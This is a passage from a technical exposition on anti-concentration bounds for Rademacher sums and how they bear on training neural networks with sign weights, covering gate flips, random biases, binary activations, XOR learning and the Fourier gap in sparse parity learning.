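Replace the normal starting weights by random signs, which have the same variance, and keep everything else. The estimates for the loss and the movement do not use the shape of the weight distribution, but the gate estimate does. On an input of length 1 whose largest entry has size M, the ratio bound limits the flip probability to 1.51·max(2R, M). A flat input has d entries of size 1/√d, so

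flip probability ≤ 3.02R + 1.51/√d.

The Berry-Esseen theorem improves this to 0.80R + 0.94/√d. Making the network wider reduces R but not the second term, because each neuron in the first hidden layer sums d terms regardless of the layer's width.

The second term is necessary. Take d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image, and let every input entry be 1/28. The pre-activation is then a multiple of 1/14 and is exactly zero with probability 0.0285, so on average this fraction of the neurons starts at the switching point. The next possible values are ±1/14 ≈ ±0.071, so the exact flip probability is the same for every R below 0.071.

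| Movement R | Gaussian weights | Sign weights, exact | Berry-Esseen bound | Ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.113 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 0.0080 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.054 |
| 0.001 | 0.00080 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000080 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.054 |

With 785 equal entries, the pre-activation is an odd multiple of 1/√785 and never zero. No gate can flip until its weight vector has moved by 0.036, but at that distance 5.7 per cent of the gates can flip. When the nonzero entries are equal, a pre-activation can be zero only if the number of them is even. A black-and-white image with 100 white pixels gives 8 per cent of the neurons a pre-activation of zero, while one with 101 white pixels gives none.

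The gradient for neurons at zero depends on a convention, because the derivative of ReLU at 0 can be set to any number between 0 and 1. The choice never matters under Gaussian weights. Du and colleagues count the gate as on at 0. If a program counts it as off, the 2.8 per cent of neurons at zero receive no gradient from that example, in addition to the 48.6 per cent whose pre-activation is negative.

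The extra term seriously weakens the proof as it stands. The sum over all N² entries of H now includes a part of size 1.88N²/(δ√d), which must stay below about λ_0/4. Since λ_0 is at most 1/2, even ten examples with δ = 0.1 would require more than 200 million input coordinates. The linearity bound for a whole layer also weakens. If 2.8 per cent of the neurons can flip however wide the layer is, the bound on the departure from linearity never drops below 0.17R.

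These are weaknesses of a worst-case sum, and they need not appear in training. If the flat inputs are perpendicular to one another, H is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is the share of neurons that are on for that input, initially about 0.514. The first gradient step pushes neurons with u_k = +1 and u_k = −1 in opposite directions, so about half of the neurons at zero switch off and the entry falls to about 0.500, which is also its value for Gaussian weights. No other gate can switch off until some weight vector has moved by 1/14, and a width of order dN prevents that. Sign weights therefore fit such data at the same rate as Gaussian weights.

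In deeper layers the difficulty shrinks as the width m grows, because each neuron sums m terms, one for each neuron in the layer below. If those neurons have outputs of similar size, the sum is exactly zero with probability at most of order 1/√m.

Published analyses of non-Gaussian weights mostly work in that limit. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that work on normal approximations to wide networks almost always assumes Gaussian weights. *Genus expansion for non-linear random matrix ensembles with applications to neural networks* (2024) extends the limit of H at initialisation to non-Gaussian and sparse weights. *Why Quantization Improves Generalization* (2022) comes closest to sign weights, analysing the training of binary-weight networks by replacing their weighted sums with normal variables. The calculations here instead apply the bounds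 for Rademacher sums directly to Du and colleagues' gate estimate.

Sign weights also occur in practice. *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks with randomly initialized, fixed weights* (2020) gives every weight in a layer the same size and trains the network only by flipping signs. In its experiments on small image benchmarks, this worked at least as well as ordinary training of all the weights. Sign flips cannot change a weight by a small amount. With weights ±1 and the flat input with 784 entries, flipping one weight shifts the pre-activation by a full step of 1/14, which switches the gate with probability 0.028.

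### Sparse inputs

The ratio bound is useless when one input entry dominates, and here sign weights can make training fail outright. Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, give the example

x = (1, 0, 0, ..., 0) and x′ = (1, 1/2, 0, ..., 0).

With sign weights, the weighted sums for x and x′ are e_1 and e_1 + e_2/2. The second term is too small to change the sign of the first, so every neuron without a bias gives both inputs the same sign. Plan and Vershynin studied one-bit compressed sensing, which tries to recover a vector from the signs of its random weighted sums. In that setting, the example means that no number of measurements with sign weights can distinguish x from x′. A neuron with Gaussian weights separates two inputs with probability equal to the angle between them divided by π, which is 0.148 here.

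Sign neurons can also fail to separate inputs that are much further apart. Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012), in *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements*, use (1, 1/2, 0, ..., 0) and (1, −1/2, 0, ..., 0), which Gaussian neurons separate with probability 0.295 and sign neurons never separate. Sign neurons also never separate the pair when 1/2 is replaced by a number just below 1, although the two vectors are then almost perpendicular. Dirksen and Mendelson (2018), in *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing*, explain that sign weights produce only two different lines through the origin in the plane, so they cut it into four pieces.

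A ReLU neuron also passes on the size of its sum, so its outputs on x and x′ differ. But when the first entry is positive and larger than the sum of the others' absolute values, each gate depends only on the sign of the neuron's first weight, so the whole layer is linear on that region. A linear function cannot fit three points on a line with labels +1, −1, +1.

The effect on training can be seen with the inputs (1, −1/2), (1, 0) and (1, 1/2), scaled to length 1, padded with zeros and given those labels. No two are parallel, so with Gaussian weights λ_0 is positive, about 0.056, and Du and colleagues' theorem guarantees zero loss for a wide enough network. With sign weights, all three inputs share their gates, so H is a multiple of the matrix of inner products between three vectors in a plane, and its smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero.

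In a wide network the failure is permanent. Every pre-activation starts with size at least 0.447, while the movement during training shrinks like 1/√m, so beyond some width no gate ever flips. Gradient descent then converges to the best linear fit, whose squared errors on the three examples add up to 2.76, compared with 3 for a network that always outputs 0. A narrower network has a better chance of avoiding the failure, since its weights have to move further and might flip a gate.

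Ai and colleagues proved that only inputs with a dominant entry cause this kind of problem. They recover a vector x of length 1 from the signs of m random sums by solving a convex optimisation problem. Their bound on the squared error has one term that shrinks like 1/√m and another proportional to √M, where M is the largest entry of x. The second term is small when x has no large entry, but more measurements do not reduce it, just as more neurons do not reduce the 1.51/√d in the flip bound.

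### Random biases

Adding an independent random bias to each neuron repairs both failures. Let the bias b be uniform between −β and β. Whatever the weights and the input are, the pre-activation S + b has size at most R only if b lies in a particular interval of length 2R, so

flip probability ≤ 2R/(2β) = R/β.

The proof does not use the weight distribution, and the bound goes to 0 as R does. If the bias also moves by up to R_b during training, R + R_b replaces R. Any other bias distribution with density at most D gives the bound 2RD by the same argument. A constant bias does not give such a bound, because it only shifts the sum.

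For the flat input with 784 entries, a small random bias with β = 1/28 is enough to make the flip probability 0.80R for small R, the same as for Gaussian weights. This is because the bias spreads each atom evenly, reaching halfway to the neighbouring atom on each side. The general bound is much looser, at 28R.

Separating sparse inputs requires larger biases. A neuron with sign weights separates (1, 0, ..., 0) from (1, 1/2, 0, ..., 0) only if −b falls between the two weighted sums. These sums are 1/2 apart and at least 1/2 from zero, so a bias smaller than 1/2 in absolute value never separates the inputs. With β = 2, the bias range has length 4, so on average exactly one neuron in eight separates the pair.

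The same bias also fixes the three-point example, where it raises the smallest eigenvalue of the average H to about 0.043, not far below the Gaussian value of 0.056. If the biases stay fixed during training, Du and colleagues' argument then works with R/2 as the flip probability, so a wide enough network reaches zero loss.

The separation argument extends to any two inputs x and x′. If β is at least as large as every possible weighted sum, a neuron separates them with probability equal to the average distance between their two sums, divided by 2β. That distance is the absolute value of a Rademacher sum with coefficients x_i − x′_i, and its average is at least ‖x − x′‖/√3 by the fourth-moment estimate. The separation probability is therefore at least ‖x − x′‖/(2√3β), or about 0.29‖x − x′‖/β. Increasing β lowers this probability because more neurons are then on for all the data or off for all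 of it.

Dirksen and Mendelson proved a much stronger version that covers all pairs at once. It applies to inputs of length at most 1, with β a suitable constant and enough neurons whose weights are random signs or have similarly light tails. With high probability, for every two inputs x and x′ more than ρ apart, the fraction of thresholds that separate them is between c‖x − x′‖ and C√(log(e/ρ))‖x − x′‖, where c and C are constants. If the inputs have at most s nonzero entries out of d, the number of neurons needed is of order s·log(ed/s), times a factor that depends on ρ. The idea comes from dithering, a signal-processing technique that adds noise to a signal before rounding it.

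Biases help Gaussian networks too. Without them, no neuron can separate two points on the same ray from the origin. Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021), in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, study two random ReLU layers with Gaussian weights and uniformly distributed biases. If two classes of inputs are at least a distance δ apart, wide enough layers make them linearly separable.

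In the first layer, a random neuron separates any two points from different classes with probability at least of order δ/β, so for finite classes the required width of that layer grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The second layer must separate a point of one class from the entire other class, which is much less likely, so it may have to be far wider. Separation of pairs also holds for sign weights, by Dirksen and Mendelson's theorem, but Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues prove separation of a point from a class only for Gaussian weights.

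### Binary activations and the surrogate gradient

Some networks save computation by restricting each neuron's output to +1 or −1, according to the sign of its pre-activation. The derivative of this step function is zero almost everywhere, so these networks are commonly trained with a surrogate gradient. The network still uses the step function to compute its output, but the gradient computation treats the function's derivative as 1 when the pre-activation lies in [−1, 1] and as 0 otherwise, so neurons with pre-activations outside this interval block the gradient.

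Suppose the weights are random signs, the n inputs are each ±1, and there is no bias or normalisation. The pre-activation is then a sum of n random signs. For n = 100 the sum is even, so 0 is the only possible value in the window, and the gradient passes with probability 0.080. For n = 101 the sum is odd, so −1 and 1 are the possible values in the window. Each has probability 0.079, so the gradient passes with probability 0.158, nearly twice the probability for n = 100.

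| Inputs | Passing fraction, no normalisation | Passing fraction after dividing by √n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.729 |
| 101 | 0.158 | 0.680 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | about 0.68 |
| 1,001 | 0.050 | about 0.68 |

The difference arises because the window includes its endpoints and so can contain two atoms. Erdős's bound for longer intervals covers this case and holds with equality when n is odd. If a program instead tests whether the pre-activation is strictly between −1 and 1, the fraction is still 0.080 for 100 inputs but falls to zero for 101, so no gradient passes.

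In a network with several such layers, the probabilities that each neuron on a path passes the gradient multiply. Once we fix the ±1 outputs of one layer, multiplying them by the next layer's random-sign weights gives independent random signs again. The next layer's pre-activations therefore have the same distribution whatever the layer below outputs, and whether one neuron passes the gradient is independent of what happens in other layers. A given path through three layers of 100 neurons is open with probability 0.080³, or about 1 in 2,000. For layers of 101 neurons, the probability is about 1 in 250.

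Dividing the sum by its standard deviation √n widens the window to all sums between −√n and √n. The window then contains 11 atoms for 100 inputs and 10 for 101 inputs, so the two fractions become 0.729 and 0.680 instead of differing by a factor of 2. Both are close to 0.683, the probability that a normal variable falls within one standard deviation of its mean. In a first layer with real-valued inputs, the corresponding step is to divide by the length of the input. By Keller and Klein's theorem, at least half of the neurons then pass the gradient on average, even when one entry dominates.

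This scaling does not remove the atom at zero. When the sum is zero, the neuron's output depends on how the program defines the sign of 0, and flipping a single incoming sign can change it. Batch normalisation, a standard layer that also subtracts each neuron's average over a batch of examples, usually moves the sums away from exact zeros, much as a bias does. It estimates the average and the scale from the data with the weights held fixed, so the passing fraction then depends on how the weighted sum varies across inputs.

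## Fixed weights and random sign inputs

When the inputs are uniform sign vectors, the weighted sum on a fresh input is a Rademacher sum at every stage of training, with the current weights as its coefficients. The hard part is to show that gradient descent keeps the weights in a form that gives strong bounds.

### The influence of one input

The influence of input i on a threshold neuron is the probability that flipping this input alone changes the output. As in the example of the five voters, the flip changes the output exactly when T, the weighted sum of the other inputs, lies in a particular interval of length 2|w_i|.

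Erdős's theorem bounds this probability for any weights and any bias. Number the weights from largest to smallest in absolute value. Then T contains i − 1 terms at least as large as |w_i|, and the influence of input i is at most

C(i − 1, ⌊(i − 1)/2⌋) / 2^(i−1) ≤ 0.80/√(i − 1) for i ≥ 2.

The largest weight may determine every output, but flipping the input with the 101st largest weight changes at most 8 per cent of them. The influences sum to the total sensitivity, which is the average number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped alone. Adding up the bounds shows that this total is at most 1 + 1.6√n.

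A different argument gives the best constant. Changing the sign of a weight and of its input leaves the distribution of the inputs the same, so we may assume that no weight is negative. Let f(x) be the output, +1 or −1. Raising x_i from −1 to +1 can then only raise f. With the other inputs fixed, the average of f(x)·x_i over the two values of x_i is 1 if the flip changes the output and 0 if it does not. The influence of input i is therefore the average of f(x)·x_i, and

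total sensitivity = average of f(x)·(x_1 + ... + x_n) ≤ average of |x_1 + ... + x_n| ≤ √n.

A majority vote over an odd number n of inputs gives equality in the first inequality. Its total sensitivity is the average of |x_1 + ... + x_n|, which is about 0.80√n, or 8.04 for 101 inputs. Parity changes with every flip, so its total sensitivity on 101 inputs is 101.

### Why proofs replace signs by normal variables

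A weighted sum of independent standard normal inputs is normal with standard deviation ‖w‖, so the probability that it falls in a given interval depends on the weights only through ‖w‖. With no bias, the sum has absolute value at most 0.1‖w‖ with probability 0.080 for every nonzero w. With sign inputs, this probability is 0 for a single nonzero weight and 0.5 for two equal weights.

The Berry-Esseen theorem justifies replacing the sum with a Gaussian when no weight is large, but its error bound is never smaller than order 1/√n. An error of this size is negligible for intervals much longer than ‖w‖/√n. However, early in training the gradient can depend on intervals of about that length.

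### Learning XOR from random signs

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) solves this problem for the XOR function. Each input is a vector of d random signs, and its label is −x_1x_2, which is +1 when the first two signs differ. Gradient descent trains both layers of a ReLU network without biases, using a fresh batch of examples at each step. The weight vectors start as random points on a sphere.

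Glasgow proved that the loss tends to zero as d grows if the number of samples is d times a power of log d. The width can range from a power of log d to a power of d. Networks that stay close to a linear function of their weights need order d² samples for this task. Any method that behaves the same way when the input space is rotated needs at least order d samples, up to logarithmic factors.

At the start of training the network's outputs are close to zero, so each neuron evolves almost independently of the others. Consider a neuron with a positive output weight a, and call D = w_1 − w_2 its signal. Let R be the weighted sum of the other d − 2 inputs. The first two inputs can be (+1, −1) or (−1, +1) with the same R, and both cases have the label +1. If the gate is in the same state for both, their effects on D cancel. The states differ only when R is smaller in size than D, so a step of size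 η increases |D| by about

(ηa/2) · P(|R| ≤ |D|).

If R were normal, the probability would be about 0.80|D|/‖w‖. Since a starts equal to ‖w‖, each step would then multiply D by about 1 + 0.40η. The sum w_1 + w_2, which responds to inputs with the other label, would shrink at the same rate. For neurons with negative output weights, the sum would grow and D would shrink. In either case, the growing quantity starts at order ‖w‖/√d, so it would need about 1.25(log d)/η steps to reach the size of the rest of the weight vector.

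The normal approximation is least reliable in the first steps. For d = 10,000, a typical starting signal is 0.014‖w‖, for which the normal probability is 0.011. The Berry-Esseen error bound for weights drawn from a sphere is about 0.018, so the theorem alone cannot show that the probability is positive. For some weights the probability is zero. If there are 101 other inputs, all with weight 1, R is odd, so a signal smaller than 1 does not grow. With 100 such inputs, R is zero 8 per cent of the time, and the push on the signal is the same size however small the signal is.

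Glasgow rules out such cases with a condition on the starting weights. A vector v with d entries is c-well-spread, for a constant c, if it has two properties:

- Its largest entry is at most (log d/√d)‖v‖, and the cubes of its entries' absolute values add up to at most 20‖v‖³/√d.
- Its d/c² smallest entries all have size at most ‖v‖/(c√d), but their sizes add up to at least ‖v‖√d/c⁵.

The first property keeps the Berry-Esseen error at order 1/√d, and the second provides many small but non-negligible terms. A random point on a sphere has both properties, except with a probability that shrinks faster than any power of 1/d.

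For well-spread weights, Glasgow proves that the sum has size at most ‖v‖/√d with probability at least a constant times 1/√d. This is the reverse of an anti-concentration bound, because it bounds the probability of a short interval from below. If we add the large terms first and the small ones last, then with at least a fixed probability the running total crosses zero among the small terms, and at that moment it is within one small step of zero. The remaining terms have a sum of size at most ‖v‖/(2√d) with probability at least 1/√d.

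The constant in this bound is ½exp(−100C⁸), where C is a large constant. Even with C = 1, this would be about 2 × 10^−44, so the theorem describes the limit of very large d and gives no useful numbers for networks of practical size. The bound still shows that the signal starts to grow. Once the signal is a large multiple of ‖w‖/√d, the Berry-Esseen error is a small and shrinking fraction of the probability, and the growth rate approaches 0.40.

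Both estimates still hold if the weights change slightly. During most of this phase, the weights on the irrelevant inputs stay close to their starting values, even though the signal grows by a factor of nearly √d. In the final steps, whose number is of order (log log d)/η, these weights may move further. Glasgow then tracks the largest of them instead, because its size relative to the length of the vector controls the Berry-Esseen error.

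The gradient for an irrelevant weight w_i depends on two short intervals of length 2|w_i|, one centred at |w_1 − w_2| and the other at |w_1 + w_2|. It is a/4 times the difference between the probabilities that the sum of the other irrelevant terms lands in each interval. These probabilities are the influences of input i at two different biases. Under the normal approximation the two probabilities are almost equal, so no irrelevant weight grows quickly enough to spoil the approximation.

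At the end of the phase, for each of the four patterns of x_1 and x_2, at least a tenth of the neurons respond to that pattern with a signal much larger than the rest of their weights. Their output weights grow along with their signals, so these neurons soon dominate the network. The loss gets close to zero after on the order of (log log d)/η more steps.

The theorem does not cover normal inputs, although its proof uses normal variables to estimate probabilities. Glasgow knew no way to extend the second phase to normal inputs, because the signal could grow in the wrong direction if the network fitted the four patterns very unevenly. In 2023 it was also unknown whether the result holds for batches of a single example.

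Later papers use the same setting with different data. LaBonte and Muthukumar's 2026 analysis of shortcuts keeps the same target but adds a third sign correlated with the label. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) replace the independent signs with groups of correlated features.

### Weights that are not spread

For weights of very uneven size, a standard method is to separate a few dominant weights from a flat remainder. Ghoshal and Saket (2019), in *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces*, credit the notion behind it, the critical index, to a 2006 paper by Rocco Servedio. Sort the weights by decreasing size and fix a number τ between 0 and 1. The critical index is the first position i at which

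w_i² ≤ τ(w_(i+1)² + ... + w_n²).

From that position on, no weight exceeds √τ times the length of the remaining vector. We can therefore fix the inputs before the critical index and treat the rest of the sum as normal, with an error of at most 1.12√τ in the probability of any interval. For the lopsided vector, with one coefficient of 0.8 and 100 of 0.06, the critical index at τ = 0.02 is 2, so we fix only the sign of the large term. A halving sequence has no critical index, because each term is larger than the length of the vector of terms after it.

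Before the critical index, removing each weight reduces the squared length of the rest by a factor of more than 1 + τ. If the critical index is very late, the weights shrink so fast that we can drop the later ones. For example, if τ = 0.02 and the critical index lies beyond 4,000, the weights after the 4,000th have a total length below 10^−12 times |w_1000|. Dropping them can change the neuron's output only if the dropped part exceeds |w_1000|, which is almost impossible, or if the remaining pre-activation is within |w_1000| of zero. Since 1,000 weights are at least that large, Erdős's theorem bounds the probability of the second case by 0.025. The neuron therefore agrees with one that keeps only its 4,000 largest weights on at least 97 per cent of sign inputs, however many inputs it has.

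Ghoshal and Saket use a similar truncation to prove a limit on learning. A DNF is an OR of ANDs of input bits or their negations, with each AND called a term, and a halfspace is the set of inputs that turn on a threshold neuron. They proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that a two-term DNF labels perfectly from data on which no function of a fixed number of halfspaces does appreciably better than a coin toss. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a network with a fixed number of threshold neurons in its first layer that beats guessing by a fixed margin, even when a two-term DNF fits the data perfectly.

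In one construction, examples with opposite labels share a large set of random bits and differ in a small remaining part. A halfspace can tell two such examples apart only if the shared bits bring its weighted sum close enough to the threshold for the small part to move it across. Anti-concentration makes it unlikely that the shared bits bring the sum this close.

The shared bits come in blocks of Q, so Ghoshal and Saket need a version of Erdős's theorem for blocks. Let c_1, ..., c_T be the coefficient vectors of T blocks, from longest to shortest, and let all the bits be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. For any constant θ, their lemma states that

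P(|weighted sum of all the bits + θ| ≤ ‖c_T‖/√T) ≤ C/√T,

where C is an absolute constant. The proof has two cases:

- **Some block is flat.** All the coefficients in this block are at most ‖c_T‖/√T. Fix the bits in every other block. A random bit is half of 1 plus a random sign, so the block's sum has a standard deviation of half the block's length, which is at least ‖c_T‖/2. By the Berry-Esseen theorem, the probability is at most 2.7/√T, of which 1.6/√T comes from the normal density and the rest from the error.
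- **No block is flat.** Every block then has a coefficient larger than ‖c_T‖/√T. Choose one such coefficient from each block and fix all the other bits. Erdős's theorem for the T chosen terms bounds the probability by 1.6/√T.

The Kolmogorov-Rogozin inequality proves the lemma without separate cases. Let r = 2‖c_T‖/√T and T ≥ 16. Each block then contributes at least r² to the sum under the square root, whether it has one large coefficient or many small ones, so the bound is at most a constant times r/√(Tr²) = 1/√T.

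### Inputs that share hidden signs

Correlations between inputs can make learning much easier. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study inputs built from hidden binary patterns, with a label that depends on how many of the relevant patterns are present. They prove that gradient descent learns the label when each relevant pattern is correlated with it. But if the patterns are independent fair bits, and the number of relevant patterns grows with the size of the problem, no efficient algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages can do appreciably better than guessing.

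In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) keep the number N of hidden signs fixed as d grows. The features form N clusters, each with a hidden random sign s_i. Feature j in cluster i is x_j = s_i·ξ_j, where ξ_j is independent noise with mean m_j. The label can be any function f(s) of the hidden signs. In the simplest case, every feature is a copy of its cluster's sign, flipped with probability δ.

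The first gradient then contains two averages. With the hidden signs fixed, the pre-activation is a sum of d independent noise terms, and Cornacchia and Massoulié replace their fluctuations by a normal variable. They average over the 2^N hidden sign patterns exactly, because N is too small for a normal approximation. The gradient for feature j in cluster i is then m_j·α_i plus a small error, where α_i is the same for the whole cluster. After one large step, the neuron depends on the hidden signs essentially through a Rademacher sum with N terms,

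u(s) = A_1s_1 + ... + A_Ns_N,

where A_i is proportional to α_i times the sum of m_j² over the cluster. The second layer can fit f only if sign patterns with different labels give different values of u, so the arithmetic of the A_i matters.

Equal starting weights can fail this test. For example, with three clusters of 3,000 features, flip probability 0.2 and starting weights 1/√9,000, the pre-activation given the hidden signs has mean 19(s_1 + s_2 + s_3) and standard deviation 0.8. The ReLU gate is therefore on almost exactly when most of the hidden signs are +1. If the target is s_1s_2, averaging s_1s_2·s_i over the four sign patterns with the gate on gives 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2 for the three clusters, so the first step adds a multiple of s_1 + s_2 − s_3 to the pre-activation. This sum is 1 both for (+1, +1, +1), which has label +1, and for (+1, −1, −1), which has label −1. For equal starting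 weights, Cornacchia and Massoulié prove learning only for targets without such collisions.

No such assumption is needed when the starting weights are Gaussian and the activation is polynomial. Any difference between two values of u is then a polynomial in normal variables. By the Carbery-Wright inequality, a polynomial of degree P in normal variables has absolute value at most t times its root mean square with probability at most C·P·t^(1/P). Collisions are therefore unlikely for a random start. No inequality of this form holds for random signs, because a nonzero polynomial in them can equal zero with probability 1/2.

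If the average of m_j² stays above a constant, the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy grows only like (log d)². The proof applies when the layers are trained one after the other, and it requires a width of order 2^N. Cornacchia and Massoulié also trained both layers of a ReLU network together on the parity of three hidden signs. With δ = 0.2, the number of samples needed was roughly constant once d was large enough. The number rose as δ approached 1/2, where the features carry no information about the hidden signs.

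## First gradients and the search for a sparse parity

The parity of a set A of ±1 inputs is their product, χ_A(x) = ∏_{i∈A} x_i, which is +1 when an even number of them equal −1. The XOR target that Glasgow's networks learn, −x_1x_2, is a parity of two inputs up to sign. In the general task, the inputs are n independent random signs, the label is y = χ_K(x) for a hidden set K of k relevant inputs, and the learner has to find K. The parity is sparse when k is small compared with n.

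With n = 101 and k = 4 there are about 4.1 million candidates for the set K. Each label supplies at most one bit, so about 22 examples carry enough information to identify K. Without label noise, Gaussian elimination finds K quickly from roughly n examples, because a parity is a linear equation in bits. But gradient descent uses the examples only through averages, which carry very little information about K. The product of two different parities is another parity, whose average is zero, so a guess that gets three of the four relevant inputs right is no more correlated with the label than one that gets all four wrong.

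The Fourier coefficient f̂(A) of a function f at the set A is the average of f(x)χ_A(x) over all sign vectors x. Its order is the number of inputs in A. Every function f on sign vectors equals the sum of f̂(A)χ_A(x) over all sets A. Squaring this sum and averaging over x removes the cross terms, so the squares of the coefficients add up to the average of f².

### What the first gradient contains

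Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that the first gradient of a ReLU neuron already depends on K. Consider a neuron with weights w, bias b and output weight u, in a network whose output starts at zero. Barak and colleagues arrange this by pairing each neuron with a copy that has the opposite output weight. They use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), whose slope at f(x) = 0 is −y. The average gradient for the weight w_i is then

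−u · (average of y · x_i · g(x)),

where g(x) is the neuron's gate. Since x_i² = 1, multiplying the label by x_i removes input i from the parity if it is relevant and adds it if it is not. So the gradient is

- −u · ĝ(K without i) for a relevant input, a coefficient of order k − 1
- −u · ĝ(K with i) for any other input, a coefficient of order k + 1.

The gate is a threshold function of the inputs. If its Fourier coefficients of order k − 1 are larger in magnitude than those of order k + 1, the k largest entries of the gradient correspond exactly to the relevant inputs. Barak and colleagues call this difference in magnitude the Fourier gap.

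### The coefficients of a majority vote

Suppose the weights are random signs, n is odd and the bias is less than 1 in absolute value. The weighted sum is then an odd number, so the bias never affects the gate. The gate is on exactly when most of the products w_i x_i, which are again independent random signs, equal +1. Its output is (1 + Maj)/2, where Maj is the majority vote of these products. Replacing x_i with w_i x_i can only change the signs of the coefficients, so every sign neuron's coefficients are half the size of the majority's.

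To compute these, take a set A of order j and an input i in A. As in the argument for total sensitivity, averaging Maj · x_i over the two values of x_i gives 1 if the other n − 1 votes tie and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is therefore a product of two factors:

Maj^(A) = P(the other n − 1 votes tie) × (average product of the other j − 1 votes in A, given a tie).

The first factor is C(n − 1, m)/2^(n−1) with m = (n − 1)/2, which is Erdős's extremal value for n − 1 coefficients. For the second, a tie means m votes of +1 and m of −1. Adding up the products over all sets of j − 1 of these votes gives the coefficient of t^(j−1) in (1 + t)^m (1 − t)^m = (1 − t²)^m. All sets have the same average by symmetry, so we divide by their number. For odd j this gives

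|Maj^(A)| = [C(n − 1, m)/2^(n−1)] · C(m, (j − 1)/2) / C(n − 1, j − 1),

and for even j the coefficient is zero.

With n = 101, the other 100 votes tie with probability 0.0796. Given a tie, two particular votes differ slightly more often than they agree, so their average product is −1/99. The coefficient of order 3 is therefore 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ in size. The average product of four votes given a tie is 0.00031, so the coefficient of order 5 is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The order-3 coefficient is larger in size by a factor of (n − k)/(k − 1), which is about 32 for k = 4.

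| k (n = 101) | Majority coefficient, relevant inputs | Majority coefficient, other inputs | Candidate sets | Examples at which sampling error equals the relevant gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.00080 | 5,050 | 320 |
| 4 | 0.00080 | 0.000025 | 4.1 million | 3.1 million |
| 6 | 0.000025 | 0.0000013 | 1.3 billion | 3.2 billion |

The last column is based on the sampling error in the gradient. The gate is on for half of the inputs, so a batch of B examples estimates each gradient entry with a standard deviation of √(0.5/B). Picking out K reliably takes several times more examples than the column gives.

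For fixed k, the tie contributes a factor of order 1/√n and the average product a factor of order n^(−(k−2)/2). The relevant coefficients therefore have order n^(−(k−1)/2), and the others are smaller by a factor of order n. Barak and colleagues prove that the gap is at least 0.03(n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2) when n is at least 4k. The number of examples needed grows as the inverse square of the gap, so about n^(k−1) examples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to identify K.

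If k is odd, k − 1 and k + 1 are both even, so the first gradient of a majority gate is zero for every weight. For a nonzero gradient, the neuron's bias must then be large enough to change the gate.

### From the gradient to a trained network

Barak and colleagues use this calculation to prove that, for even k and odd n of at least order k⁴ log(nk/ε), training a ReLU network whose weights start as random signs brings its average hinge loss to at most ε. The theorem requires width of order 2^k · k · log(k/ε), which doesn't depend on n, and batches of order n^k log(n/ε) examples. The number of training steps is polynomial in n, the width and 1/ε.

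The first step alone identifies K. Its weight decay erases the starting weights, so each new weight vector is a scaled copy of the gradient. The proof then uses neurons whose starting weights on the k relevant inputs all have the sign that the output weight requires. With exact gradients, such a neuron gets weight 1/(2k) on every relevant input and a weight smaller by the factor (k − 1)/(n − k) on the others. For n = 101 and k = 4, the weights are 0.125 and 0.0039. The 97 irrelevant inputs contribute a Rademacher sum with standard deviation 0.038, while the contribution of the four relevant inputs changes in steps of 0.25.

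So the neuron responds almost entirely to the number of relevant inputs equal to +1, which determines the parity. Later steps train only the output weights, which is a convex problem, and k such neurons with different biases suffice to represent the parity. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that the irrelevant inputs contribute little. Batches must be large because errors in about n irrelevant weights add up to a disturbance √n times as large as each error. Each gradient entry must therefore be √n times more precise than identifying K requires, which takes n times as many examples.

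### The experiments and the long plateau

The theorem covers only part of what happens in practice. Barak and colleagues trained networks on every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three loss functions, and starting weights drawn from uniform, Gaussian or random-sign distributions. The 15 main architectures included two-layer networks of 10 to 1,000 ReLU neurons, similar networks with polynomial activations, and single neurons with oscillating activations. A setting counted as a success if, for at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs classified all 8,192 test examples correctly. Every setting succeeded within 100,000 steps. Networks of the minimum width k, and a small Transformer, needed batches of at least 16.

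The criterion is lenient, and the problems are small. On larger problems, the number of steps grew faster with n than expected from the small ones. Even so, training worked with batches of a single example, whereas the theorem requires batches of about n^k examples.

In most settings the error stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues found evidence that training was not a random search that eventually got lucky, though the error curve looks like one. None of a million repeated runs finished early, as a lucky search sometimes would, and the finishing time depended much more on the starting weights than on the examples.

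They explain the plateau with a simplified network. It splits the inputs into k blocks, each containing one relevant input, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums together. The average gradient is then zero for all weights on irrelevant inputs. If every weight starts at 1 and the steps are infinitesimal, the weight v on each relevant input grows at the rate v^(k−1).

The sign of a block's sum follows its relevant input whenever the sum R of the other terms is smaller in size than v, and is otherwise independent of that input. The accuracy of the network is therefore

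1/2 + (1/2) · P(|R| < v)^k.

R is a Rademacher sum, and an upper bound on the probability that it falls in a short interval shows why accuracy stays near one half. For k = 4 and blocks of 25 inputs, v has quadrupled to 4 after 94 per cent of the time it takes to grow without limit, but accuracy is still only 52 per cent.

### The statistical-query limit

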